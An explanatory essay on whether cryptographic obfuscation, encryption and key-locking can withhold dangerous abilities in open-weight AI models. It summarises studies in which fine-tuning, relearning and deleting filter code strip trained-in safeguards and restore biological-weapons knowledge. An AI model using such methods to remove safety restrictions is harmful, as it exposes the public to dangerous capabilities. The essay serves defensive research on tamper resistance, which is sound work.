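# What program obfuscation, undetectable backdoors and watermarking theory imply about locking capabilities in neural network weights

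## What it would mean to lock a capability in published weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Some developers would like to release a model this way but withhold one ability. For example, they might want the model to write software and translate letters for everybody, but to refuse help with dangerous virology to everyone, or to everyone except people they have approved. A capability lock is any change to the model before release that is meant to withhold an ability in this way. It has to work against the weight holder, a person who has the complete model on their own machine and can do anything with it that their computing budget allows.

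Cryptographers have long studied the related question of whether a programmer can hide something inside a program from someone who has the program. They have proved that this is possible for some programs and some kinds of hiding, and impossible for others. It isn't obvious what these results imply for a file of neural network weights, because each theorem makes assumptions about the program, the secret and the attacker, and a released language model satisfies only some of those assumptions.

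### What a weight holder can do

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's guess at the next word of a text with the real next word, then shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Fine-tuning briefly continues this procedure from the finished weights, using a smaller and more specialised collection of text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that "open-weight" means less than "open source", since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and code private. This hardly matters to an attacker, because the weights are enough to run the model and to train it further.

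Someone with the weights on disk can run the model without a company watching the requests. They can read every number in the file and every intermediate value of a computation. They can edit the model by deleting neurons, rounding the weights or merging it with another model, and they can fine-tune it on any text. They can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. The paper also describes a filter that runs as a separate program beside the model as trivial to disable.

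A release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o when an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users excessively. OpenAI can't do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the open-weight model developer Z.AI, sorts attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf bypass tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can strip a safeguard once and upload the modified model, after which ordinary users only need to download it. A lock therefore has to hold against the best-equipped attacker who tries to break it.

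### Trained-in safeguards and the appeal to cryptography

Developers usually lock a capability today by training the model further, either to refuse dangerous requests or through "unlearning", which aims to erase a topic. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a method that also trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper reports safeguards that survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights.

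Results like that have not held up well. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences against relearning, in which further training on data from outside the model restores a missing or suppressed ability. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. At the lowest rate, the model defended with TAR still scored about 31% after 510 steps. At thirty times that rate, it passed 60% after 66 steps. None of the ten defences withstood the whole range of rates.

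One reason to expect this is that the developer commits to a defence before release, whereas the attacker looks at the released weights and then decides how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and found that each was designed around a limited picture of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack. They then tested six of the fifteen on four models by training for longer, and all 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than the one released. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks ruined the model's general ability. The loss of ability is a partial success for the defender, because a harmful model that can no longer write coherently is of little use.

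*TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, also found current defences of this type largely unsuccessful. Casper and colleagues say the best defences withstand several hundred training steps when people other than their inventors test them. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

This record partly explains why people in the debate look to cryptography, where a defence can come with a proof that covers every attacker within stated resource limits. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who accepts a linear increase in model size can undo a whole family of defences that slow training, including their own. In their impact statement, they name cryptographic methods among the promising directions that remain, and in their discussion they mention functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function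 of the data and nothing else. Concordia AI and Z.AI list encryption of the parameters, with key management on the graphics processor, and judge such methods conceptually promising but undemonstrated at the scale of frontier models.

Casper and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They consider homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt inputs for it. Existing software can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than current models have. They also do not count such a release as open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run the model on their own.

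These passages are all brief and name techniques rather than theorems. Whether any theorem supports the hope depends on what the lock must achieve.

### Two models, S and H

Suppose two models, S and H, have the same architecture and size. S has only benign abilities, while H has all of those and one dangerous ability. Let $D$ be the set of prompts on which H shows the dangerous ability. The two models give the same output on every prompt outside $D$. H answers prompts in $D$ competently, while S responds to each with the same statement that it cannot help.

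This is an idealisation, because two networks from separate training runs will not agree on every prompt, and no ability comes with a list of the prompts that call on it. The nearest thing in practice is perhaps the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules of a language model that the developer can switch on or off. With a module off, models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters reportedly approximate ones that never saw that category of data. No such S exists for an ability too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and Anthropic, an AI company that collaborated on the research, cautions that this may be true of some abilities with both good and bad uses.

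A developer who has both models can withhold the ability in three ways. The simplest is to delete it by releasing S and keeping H private. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) does this by filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. The file then contains nothing to uncover, and an attacker has to teach the model the material. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a strongly filtered model from that project passed the 60% mark after about 126 training steps at the highest learning rate, compared with 10 for an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Deletion therefore increased the number of steps needed by a factor of roughly twelve. It also denies H to everyone, including approved users.

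The developer can instead release a key-locked model, which shows the dangerous ability only to someone with a secret key and otherwise behaves like S. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes small key-locked models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The key lists which components of the network, amounting to about 5% of the weights, to swap between layers. The published file runs as an ordinary model unless the user first makes these swaps, which turn it into a different one. The researchers taught the swapped version of the smaller model 400 invented facts about people. It recalled all of them, while the public version recalled none.

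Alternatively, the developer can release H with a built-in filter, which needs no key. The file contains H followed by a check that replaces any output showing the dangerous ability with the fixed line that S would print. Such a filter is tempting when Anthropic's worry applies and nobody can produce a clean S.

A person without a key who only sends prompts can't tell the three releases apart, because each computes the same function as S. The releases differ in what else the file contains, so whether the lock works depends on whether someone who has the file can access the rest.

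### A password check and an encrypted add-on

The simplest key lock is one line of code that compares the start of the prompt with a stored password, then runs H if they match and S if they do not. The weight holder can find the comparison and delete it. This works even if the file stores only $f(p)$, where $p$ is the password and $f$ is a one-way function, easy to compute and infeasible to invert. The holder cannot learn $p$ but does not need it, because the file also contains H in full. A naive built-in filter fails in the same way, because the holder can read the output of H before it reaches the filter.

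A network that has learned to respond to a password has no password-checking line to delete, because training has spread the check across the weights. The lock is still weak, which El Feghali and colleagues attribute to the password being part of the input. An attacker can fine-tune the model to show the locked behaviour without knowing the password, and in earlier experiments a few demonstrations were enough.

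The encrypted add-on does better. Let $\Delta = H - S$ be the list of differences between the weights of the two models. The developer publishes S unencrypted, together with $\Delta$ encrypted under a key $k$. Ordinary file encryption is enough, even for billions of weights. Without $k$, the encrypted part is as useless as noise, so the holder can do no more than they could with S alone.

This lock works until somebody uses it. To run H, an approved user decrypts $\Delta$ and adds it to S, which gives them H as an ordinary file that can be copied, uploaded or stolen. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a similar scheme that overwrites a small set of sensitive weights to make the model unusable. The key is the list of those weights' positions and original values, so whoever has the key has the missing piece of the model. The swaps of El Feghali and colleagues also leave the unlocked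 model unprotected once a user has made them.

Encryption does not help with the built-in filter. Everybody must be able to run H at any time, with the check attached, and if a computer can decrypt H to run it, so can the computer's owner. The developer needs a way to let people run something they cannot read. (The OML proposal, short for "open, monetizable and loyal", has much the same goal for commercial reasons.) Cryptographers call the general task program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but its code is unintelligible.

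### The lock as a game

We need a test for "unintelligible", and cryptographers usually define one as a game with fixed rules. In the game in *On the Cryptographic Futility of Non-Collapsing Measurements* (2025), for example, an attacker submits two programs that compute the same function, receives a scrambled version of one of them, and guesses which it was. A game for capability locks could run as follows.

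1. The developer picks a random key $k$, applies the locking method to S and H, and publishes the resulting file $W$.
2. The attacker receives $W$, a full description of the locking method, whatever outside data they can find, and a computing budget. They do not receive $k$.
3. The attacker hands in a model $M$ of their own making.
4. A referee tests $M$ on fresh prompts, some from $D$ and some benign. The attacker wins if $M$ reaches a set mark on both.

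Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the method and that only the key is secret. The benign half of the test follows Zloczower and colleagues, whose attacker also wants a model that is harmful and still capable.

The attacker's chance of winning is not yet a fair measure of the lock. With enough data and computing power they could train a model from scratch and win against any lock whatever, including deletion. Rosati and colleagues deal with this by excluding attackers who can afford to train from scratch or to distil the model, which means training a new model on its outputs. A baseline does the job without the exclusion. Play the game a second time, but hand the attacker S in place of $W$, and compare:

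$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[A \text{ wins given } W] - \Pr[A' \text{ wins given } S].$$

Here $A$ is any attacker on the locked file, and $A'$ is the best attacker with about the same data and budget who holds only S. The lock is secure if, for every $A$, the advantage is at most slightly above zero. A lock that meets this definition is guaranteed to be as good as deleting the capability, but no better. If an attacker can relearn the capability from S in an afternoon, even a perfect lock delays them by only that long.

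Security needs a different test when the attacker is an approved user or has stolen a key. Such a person can already run H, so the referee's test in step 4 is pointless. The test should instead be whether they can get anything beyond H's answers to their prompts, in particular a copy of H that works without the key and that they can pass on or fine-tune. The encrypted add-on is secure against outsiders but fails this test completely.

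### The cryptographic terms

Cryptography gives "a sliver above zero" and "within the budget" exact meanings in terms of a security parameter $\lambda$, which can be thought of as the key length in bits. An efficient adversary is an attacker whose running time grows at most polynomially with $\lambda$, for example as $\lambda^3$. Fine-tuning for tens of dollars is efficient by any standard. A probability is negligible if, as $\lambda$ grows, it eventually drops below $1/p(\lambda)$ for every polynomial $p$. The chance of guessing a random key in one try is $2^{-\lambda}$, which is negligible; at $\lambda = 128$ it is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. By contrast, $1/\lambda^{10}$ is not negligible. If an attack has a negligible chance of success, an efficient adversary who repeats it as often as time permits still has only a negligible chance of success.

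A one-way function is a function $f$ that is quick to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient adversary who sees $f(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. Cryptographers use candidates that have resisted every attack so far, and nearly everything else in cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist or makes a stronger assumption.

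A pseudorandom generator (PRG) stretches a short random key into a longer string that no efficient adversary can tell from a random one. A PRG that turns $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits has at most $2^{\lambda}$ possible outputs, out of $2^{2\lambda}$ strings of that length, so a random string is almost certainly not an output.

A digital signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner can use to sign any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. An efficient adversary who has seen many signed messages has only a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new one. Verification doesn't require the secret key, so a programmer can include the verifying code in a published program without giving anyone else the ability to sign.

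Two random objects $X$ and $Y$, such as two files, are indistinguishable if every efficient test $T$ that outputs 0 or 1 treats them almost alike, meaning that

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(X)=1] - \Pr[T(Y)=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible. The promise of a PRG is of this form, with its output as $X$ and a random string as $Y$.

A simulator is an efficient algorithm that receives only what the adversary may legitimately know and produces something indistinguishable from what the adversary actually sees. If a simulator exists, the adversary learns nothing useful from the real thing, because they could have produced an equivalent themselves. For the encrypted add-on, someone who holds only S can simulate the release by encrypting a file of zeros as long as $\Delta$ under their own key and putting it alongside S. If the encryption is secure, the result is indistinguishable from the developer's release. If some efficient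 attacker won the lock game noticeably more often with the real release than with the imitation, running that attacker and then the referee's test would tell the two apart, which contradicts the encryption's security. So an efficient attacker does not do noticeably better with the real release than with S alone.

Most theorems on obfuscation concern Boolean circuits, which are fixed, loop-free arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn input bits into output bits. A neural network at finite precision can be written as one, because the prompt has a maximum length and the computer stores each weight and intermediate value in a fixed number of bits, often 16. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers, for example, takes 32 bits of input, and gates can carry out any operation on a fixed number of bits. The same is true of additions and of the curved functions between layers. Joining these pieces in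 order, with the weights wired in as constants, gives a circuit that reproduces the network bit for bit. If the model picks its words partly at random, the random bits are one more input. At roughly a thousand gates per multiplication, a model with 8 billion weights needs on the order of $10^{13}$ gates for each word it produces.

A theorem about every circuit therefore applies to S and H, but a theorem that some circuit resists obfuscation doesn't tell us whether S and H do, because that circuit may look nothing like a language model.

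## Virtual black-box obfuscation and the proof that it cannot work for every program

A built-in filter depends on program obfuscation, the most demanding form of which is virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. An obfuscator satisfies VBB if having its scrambled version of a program is no more useful than sending inputs to the original on someone else's computer and reading the outputs. Cryptographers call each such input a query and this kind of access black-box access.

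In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 conference paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues made this definition precise and proved that no obfuscator satisfies it for every program. Whether this result means that nobody can lock a capability inside published weights depends on how the proof works and which programs it covers.

### The definition, and why it would give the ideal filter

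The definition applies to circuits, and so to neural networks. The scrambled circuit $O(C)$ has to compute the same function as $C$ and be at most polynomially larger. In addition, for every efficient adversary $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $\mathrm{Sim}$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[\mathrm{Sim}^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible in the size of $C$. Here $A$ reads the scrambled code and outputs one bit, which can be its answer to any yes-or-no question about the program. $\mathrm{Sim}$ receives only the length of $C$ (the notation $1^{|C|}$ means a string of that many ones) and the replies to its queries. If the two output 1 almost equally often, $A$ got nothing from the code that it could not have got from queries.

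The size condition rules out the trivial solution of publishing a table that lists every input with its output. Such a table would hide everything about how the program works, but for a chatbot that accepts prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would have $10^{500}$ rows.

The definition restricts $A$ to one bit of output because a stronger requirement fails immediately. If $A$ could output something longer and the simulator had to match it, $A$ could output $O(C)$ itself, which is a working copy of the program. A simulator that can only query the program cannot produce a working copy when the function is hard to learn from its replies. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the weakest definition they could formulate, which makes the impossibility proof stronger.

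Even this weak version would give the ideal built-in filter. Let $F$ be the file containing H and its filter, and let S be padded with dummy gates until it is as large as $F$. The attacker and the referee of the lock game together form a single algorithm $A$, which reads a file, builds a model, tests it and outputs 1 if the model passes. A simulator that only sends queries gets the same replies from $F$ as from S, so it outputs 1 equally often in both cases. By the definition, $A$ must output 1 almost equally often on $O(F)$ and on $O(S)$. If the obfuscator is efficient, anyone who has S can compute $O(S)$, so an attacker who has $O(F)$ has at most a negligible advantage over someone who has only S.

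VBB would also help when nobody can produce a clean S. The comparison would then be with a person who can only query the filtered model. Barak and colleagues give a similar example. Alice has found a fast way to factor integers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses this method to break RSA, a widely used encryption system. If she could obfuscate the program, Bob could break RSA without acquiring a factoring algorithm.

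### A program and its tester

The proof starts with two small programs that share two secrets, $a$ and $b$. Suppose each secret is a random string of 128 bits. The first program returns $b$ if someone enters exactly $a$, and a string of zeros otherwise:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } x=a\\ 0^{128} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second program, $T$, is a tester. Its input is the code of another program $P$. It runs $P$ on $a$ and checks the result:

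$$T(P)=\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The tester gives up after a fixed number of steps, in case $P$ never stops.)

A person with scrambled versions of both programs can enter the code of the scrambled $C$ into the scrambled $T$ and get the answer 1. This works however thorough the scrambling is, because the scrambled $C$ still returns $b$ on input $a$, and the scrambled $T$ still runs whatever program it receives and checks the result. The person doesn't need to understand either program or know $a$ or $b$.

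A person who can only send queries doesn't know $a$ or $b$. $C$ returns zeros unless they happen to guess $a$, and $T$ returns 0 unless they send it a program that outputs $b$ on input $a$.

This doesn't yet contradict the definition, because a simulator could match the attacker's result by always outputting 1. Barak and colleagues therefore add a second case, in which a dummy program $Z$ that always returns zeros replaces $C$. An attacker with the code runs $T$ on $Z$ and gets 0, unless $b$ is all zeros, which has probability $2^{-128}$. The attacker therefore outputs 1 in the first case and almost always 0 in the second. A simulator with only queries can't tell the cases apart, since $C$ and $Z$ give the same reply to every input except $a$. It must output 1 about equally often in both, so it fails to match the attacker in at least one of them.

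The definition concerns a single program, so the proof combines $C$ and $T$ into one. The combined program takes an extra bit at the start of its input and behaves like $C$ if the bit is 0 and like $T$ if it is 1. The attacker makes two copies of the scrambled code, fixes the extra bit to 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and runs the second copy with the first as its input.

Block (2026), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a university lecture, gives a compact variant with a third random secret $c$:

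$$P(x)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } x=a\\ c & \text{if } x \text{, run as a program on } a\text{, outputs } b\\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker runs the scrambled code once, with that same code as the input. The code is a program that outputs $b$ on input $a$, so it meets the condition in the second line and the result is $c$.

A query succeeds if it equals $a$ or if it is a program that happens to output $b$ on $a$. Each has a chance of about $2^{-128}$, so $q$ queries succeed with probability at most about $2q/2^{128}$. Someone who sent a billion queries a second for 36 years would make roughly $2^{60}$ queries, and the chance that any of them succeeded would be about $2^{-67}$, or $7\times 10^{-21}$.

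Barak and colleagues trace all their impossibility proofs to the difference between having a program's code and only being able to query it. Code is a short, complete description of a function, and one can compute on it or feed it to another program. Replies to queries don't provide such a description unless the function is simple enough to learn from them.

### Why circuits need an encryption trick

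Nobody can run a neural network on its own weights in this way, because the weights do not fit in its input. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, far more than a prompt can hold. Circuits in general have the same problem, because a circuit has a fixed number of input bits and its description is longer than that. Splitting the joined circuit into two parts doesn't help, since each part is about as large as the whole.

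Barak and colleagues get around this by letting the tester examine a large circuit one gate at a time. The new tester contains a secret encryption key and offers three services:

1. It hands out the bits of $a$ in encrypted form.
2. It takes two encrypted bits and the name of a logical operation such as AND, decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns the result encrypted.
3. It takes 128 encrypted bits and returns $a$ if they decrypt to $b$.

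The attacker has the scrambled circuit for $C$ and can see its gates, even if their arrangement makes no sense. They ask for the encrypted bits of $a$ and then go through the circuit, using the second service once for each gate. This gives them an encryption of $C$'s output on $a$, which is $b$. They submit it to the third service and receive $a$. However large the circuit is, each request to the second service contains only two encrypted bits and an operation, and the request to the third contains 128 encrypted bits.

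A person without the code can use the same three services but has no circuit to work through. The encrypted bits of $a$ tell them nothing, and they don't know which operations would turn $a$ into $b$. For this, the encryption has to stay secure even though the tester computes on encrypted bits for anyone who asks. Barak and colleagues show that suitable encryption exists if one-way functions do. (Fully homomorphic encryption makes the second service unnecessary, because anyone can then compute on the encrypted bits without help. Block's lecture uses it, but nobody knew how to build it in 2001.)

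The theorem for circuits therefore assumes that one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues drop this assumption for efficient obfuscators, because an efficient VBB obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. Obfuscating a program that contains a secret would be easy, but recovering the secret would be hard. So if one-way functions don't exist, efficient VBB obfuscators don't either.

They also strengthen the result by adding a third component, which reveals the rest of the program to anyone who enters $a$. For the resulting family of programs, an attacker can recover the complete original source code from any program that computes the same function. The obfuscator fails even if it has unlimited time and aims to hide only one particular bit, because the recovery depends only on what the scrambled program computes.

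### Approximate copies and shallow networks

A developer might accept a scrambled model that makes occasional mistakes, and this could conceivably avoid the theorem. The gate-by-gate attack sends the tester requests that depend on how the scrambled $C$ is wired, so an obfuscator could make the tester return wrong answers to exactly those requests.

Barak and colleagues close this gap by changing the tester so that the attacker can obtain a fresh random encryption at each step. Each request then depends on the wiring only through two hidden bits and one of 16 logical operations, giving 64 combinations. If the scrambled program answers each fixed input correctly with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, it answers a request incorrectly with probability at most $64\varepsilon$. The attacker therefore recovers the source code with probability at least $1-\varepsilon\,p(k)$, where $p$ is a polynomial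 and $k$ is the length of the secrets.

That result requires the guarantee to hold for every input, with the probability taken over the obfuscator's random choices. A released language model would more plausibly be right on most prompts and wrong on others. Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation is possible if the scrambled program only has to be right on average over some distribution of inputs. Bitansky and Paneth (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, showed that it is still impossible, again for specially constructed functions and under a standard cryptographic assumption.

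Barak and colleagues show that restricting obfuscation to simple circuits helps very little. Even the complexity class $\mathrm{TC}^0$, which is close to neural networks, contains programs that no obfuscator can protect. It consists of polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers, built from threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, which is roughly what an artificial neuron does when it adds up weighted inputs and fires above a certain level.

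This result needs a stronger assumption than one-way functions. The proof requires a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient adversary can tell from random ones, and it must fit into a fixed number of threshold layers. Naor and Reingold constructed such a function that is secure if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The construction also works under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption about exponents in certain groups. Cryptographers widely believe that both assumptions hold for ordinary computers, although a large quantum computer would break them.

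A neural network architecture can be shallow or repetitive and still fall under the impossibility result. If it is large enough to include these threshold circuits, some setting of its weights computes one of the counterexamples, so no method can provide VBB obfuscation for every setting. The result does not establish which settings training produces.

### What else the attacker has

The definition so far gives the attacker only the scrambled program. Someone who holds a real model's weights also has textbooks, earlier releases from the same developer and competitors' models. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that any useful obfuscator must remain secure when the attacker has such extra data, which they call auxiliary input. Their definition gives the simulator the same data as the attacker, so anything the data alone reveals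 does not count as a failure of the obfuscator.

One example is very close to the case of two sister models. Alice can decrypt her mail with a secret key. She gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts a message and shows the result only if it begins with the subject "travel". A month later she gives him a second program, made from the same key, that shows only messages about recruiting. Bob now has two filtered versions of one ability. Alice needs a guarantee that the two programs together reveal nothing beyond the travel and recruiting mail. Ordinary VBB does not provide this guarantee because it covers only one program at a time.

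Suppose a developer does the same with H, publishing a version that blocks questions about viruses and later one that blocks only questions about explosives. Anyone with both files can ask each version the questions that the other blocks. No obfuscator could prevent this, because it requires only querying the two versions. VBB with auxiliary input would at least guarantee that the two files together reveal nothing more than such queries do.

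Goldwasser and Kalai distinguish two kinds of extra data. Dependent data may be related to the particular program, as Bob's second program is related to his first. Independent data is fixed before the developer chooses the program at random from a known family. They prove that some natural programs cannot be obfuscated even when the attacker's only extra data is independent.

The programs in this proof answer a request $x$ only if the user supplies a valid credential for $x$. For example, a certificate authority might sign a statement about a number only for someone who knows its square root modulo another number. Such a program resembles a key-locked model that answers approved users. The theorem needs no unproven assumption. It applies when the credential check can express any puzzle whose solutions are quick to verify, and when the program behind the check is, for instance, a pseudorandom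 function or a secure encryption algorithm.

The extra data in the proof is a second program of a similar kind, chosen independently and also obfuscated. The attacker runs this second program on the code of the first, which serves as a credential. As before, one program is run on another, but the testing program is now supplied separately.

For dependent data, Goldwasser and Kalai could prove only that at least one of two classes of program resists obfuscation. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) assumed witness encryption, which locks a message with a puzzle so that anyone with a solution can read it. This gave them a definite and much broader result, covering every family of functions with what they call super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. In such a family, the outputs on some manageable set of inputs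 look so random that no efficient method can compress them into a small program using queries alone.

A numerical example shows why this is enough. Suppose the obfuscated program is one megabyte long, or 8 million bits, and computes a pseudorandom function with 128-bit outputs. Its outputs on 100,000 inputs total 12.8 million bits. If those bits were truly random, the chance that any program of at most 8 million bits could reproduce them would be about $2^{-4{,}800{,}000}$. Now suppose someone encrypts a secret bit so that reading it requires a program of at most 8 million bits that gives the right outputs on those inputs. The weight holder can read the bit because the obfuscated program meets this requirement. Someone with only query access can get the outputs but has no program that short, and finding one would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one.

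Bitansky and colleagues extend this impossibility result to independent data if there exists a weaker form of obfuscation that only makes programs of the same size and behaviour look alike once scrambled. They also prove that security with auxiliary data is equivalent to having a universal simulator, which works for any attacker whose code it receives, because that code can contain the auxiliary data. The original definition requires only that a simulator exist for each attacker, not that anyone could find it.

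These results matter to developers because they show that a proof of security has to state what else the attacker may have. They are much less useful to an actual attacker, because the damaging item in each proof is an encrypted message or a program that somebody built to respond to a short working copy of the obfuscated program. Virology textbooks and ordinary sister models are not built to do that. A person who knew H well enough to prepare an encrypted message revealing its secrets could more easily publish H.

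The pseudo-entropy condition is also demanding. A language model would meet it only if its replies to some set of prompts looked more random than its weights can account for. Pseudorandom functions are designed to have this property. Next-word prediction trains a model to follow the patterns in its data, so there is little reason to expect its replies to have it. A release that included a cryptographic routine, such as one that signs the model's outputs, could meet the condition.

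### Passwords and other secrets that code can hide

Some programs can be obfuscated. The simplest useful ones are point functions, which return 1 on a single secret input and 0 on everything else, as a password check does. Goldwasser and Kalai report that Canetti in 1997 and Wee in 2005 showed how to obfuscate point functions under different strong assumptions, although in a slightly weaker sense than full VBB. Goldwasser and Kalai add that any such obfuscator remains secure when the attacker has independent extra data.

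An obfuscated point function protects a password better than a one-way function, which makes it infeasible to recover the whole password but might reveal half of it. The obfuscated point function reveals only whether a particular guess is right. It doesn't secure the naive password lock on its own, because the weight holder can still delete the check, so the hidden program has to contain something the user needs.

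Lockable obfuscation, which also goes by the name compute-and-compare obfuscation, allows this. Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2017), in *Lockable Obfuscation*, and Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, developed it independently. The programs it protects have the form

$$L(x)=\begin{cases} m & \text{if } f(x)=y\\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

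where $f$ is any efficient function, $y$ is a secret lock value and $m$ is a hidden message. If $y$ is random and independent of everything else that the attacker has, the scrambled program hides $f$, $y$ and $m$ together. A simulator that knows only their sizes can produce a file that no efficient adversary can tell from the real one. It doesn't even need to query the program, because every query that the attacker can think of returns nothing.

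The security rests on the learning-with-errors assumption. It concerns many linear equations in the same unknown numbers, modulo some integer, with a small random error added to the right-hand side of each. The assumption is that no efficient adversary can tell these right-hand sides from random numbers. Without the errors, the system could be solved with school algebra. Much of homomorphic encryption relies on the same assumption, and no efficient attack on it is known, even using a quantum computer.

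The construction also uses homomorphic encryption. Roughly, the developer publishes $f$ in encrypted form, and the user computes an encryption of $f(x)$ from it. A second component decrypts this result and compares it with $y$ without revealing either. It consists of matrices with small errors, chosen so that the result of the user's calculation is near a prearranged value only if every bit of $f(x)$ matches $y$. That value encodes the message.

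A developer could use this to release the key of the encrypted add-on. The published file would contain S, the encrypted difference $\Delta$, and a lockable program whose message $m$ is the decryption key. If $f$ decrypts its input with another key hidden inside the program, the developer can give each approved user a different encryption of $y$ as a token. Every token unlocks $m$, and the developer can issue new ones long after publishing the file.

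The proof that outsiders gain nothing has two steps. The first replaces the lockable program with the simulator's output, which contains no information about the decryption key. The second replaces the encrypted $\Delta$ with an encryption of zeros, as in the argument for the encrypted add-on. No efficient adversary can detect either change, and anyone who has S can make the resulting file.

Ordinary encryption does the same job with less effort when there is a single shared password. Lockable obfuscation also has the same main weakness as the encrypted add-on, because approved users still end up with an unprotected copy of H.

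It also cannot provide a built-in filter, because it protects programs that return nothing to people without the secret, whereas a filtered model has to answer millions of such people. Even a rule such as "release the key to anyone with a valid signature from the developer" does not fit the required form directly. If $f$ checks the signature and then outputs $y$, it must contain $y$, so $y$ is no longer independent of $f$.

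The two programs from the impossibility proof fit the form. $C$ compares its input with $a$ and releases $b$ if they match. The tester $T$ runs its input on $a$, compares the result with $b$ and releases 1 if they match. Lockable obfuscation can therefore hide either program from an attacker who has only that one. If the attacker has both, the scrambled $C$ is extra data related to the lock value of $T$, so the security condition no longer holds.

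### Does the theorem rule out capability locks?

Someone might argue that capability locks are impossible because they need VBB, and nobody can achieve VBB for a language model. The reasoning would be that a language model is a circuit, and no obfuscator achieves VBB for every circuit.

The conclusion about language models doesn't follow from the first two claims, though both are true. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all circuits, and its proof constructs circuits that no method can obfuscate. Those circuits contain long random secrets and a component that tests whether another program is the right one. A model trained to continue text has no obvious counterpart to that component. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and consider it an interesting question whether some restricted class of useful programs can be obfuscated.

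One reply to the objection that the counterexamples are contrived is that they can be hidden inside useful programs. Barak and colleagues construct a digital signature scheme that is secure against anyone who sees only signatures, but anyone who has a program that produces the signatures can recover the signing key. They attach an unobfuscatable program to an ordinary signature scheme and encrypt the signing key with a secret from that program. They also build encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions with the same flaw.

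The method would also work on a model. A developer could attach an unobfuscatable program to S and have the combined program also output $\Delta$ encrypted under a secret that any copy of the attached program's code reveals. Anyone with the weights could then obtain H, whatever obfuscator the developer used, but people who only send queries could not. So it is possible to build a model with a hidden capability that no obfuscator can protect. A developer who wants a working lock would not build one, but a general proof that some method locks every model would have to account for such models.

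The results on auxiliary data are a better reply, because they cover whole families of standard cryptographic functions that nobody designed to fail. In those proofs, the extra data is contrived instead of the program. The results are strong evidence against any plan to obfuscate a cryptographic algorithm and rely on VBB in a larger system. They are weaker evidence against obfuscating a language model, which probably lacks the pseudo-entropy that the proofs require.

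A capability lock does not need VBB. The encrypted add-on keeps outsiders from H without obfuscating anything. VBB also requires much more than a lock does, because it fails if the code reveals any fact that queries would not. A scrambled file that revealed how many layers H has could violate VBB and still keep outsiders from using the dangerous ability. By contrast, a function that anyone can learn completely from queries satisfies VBB trivially, because the developer can publish what a learner would have reconstructed.

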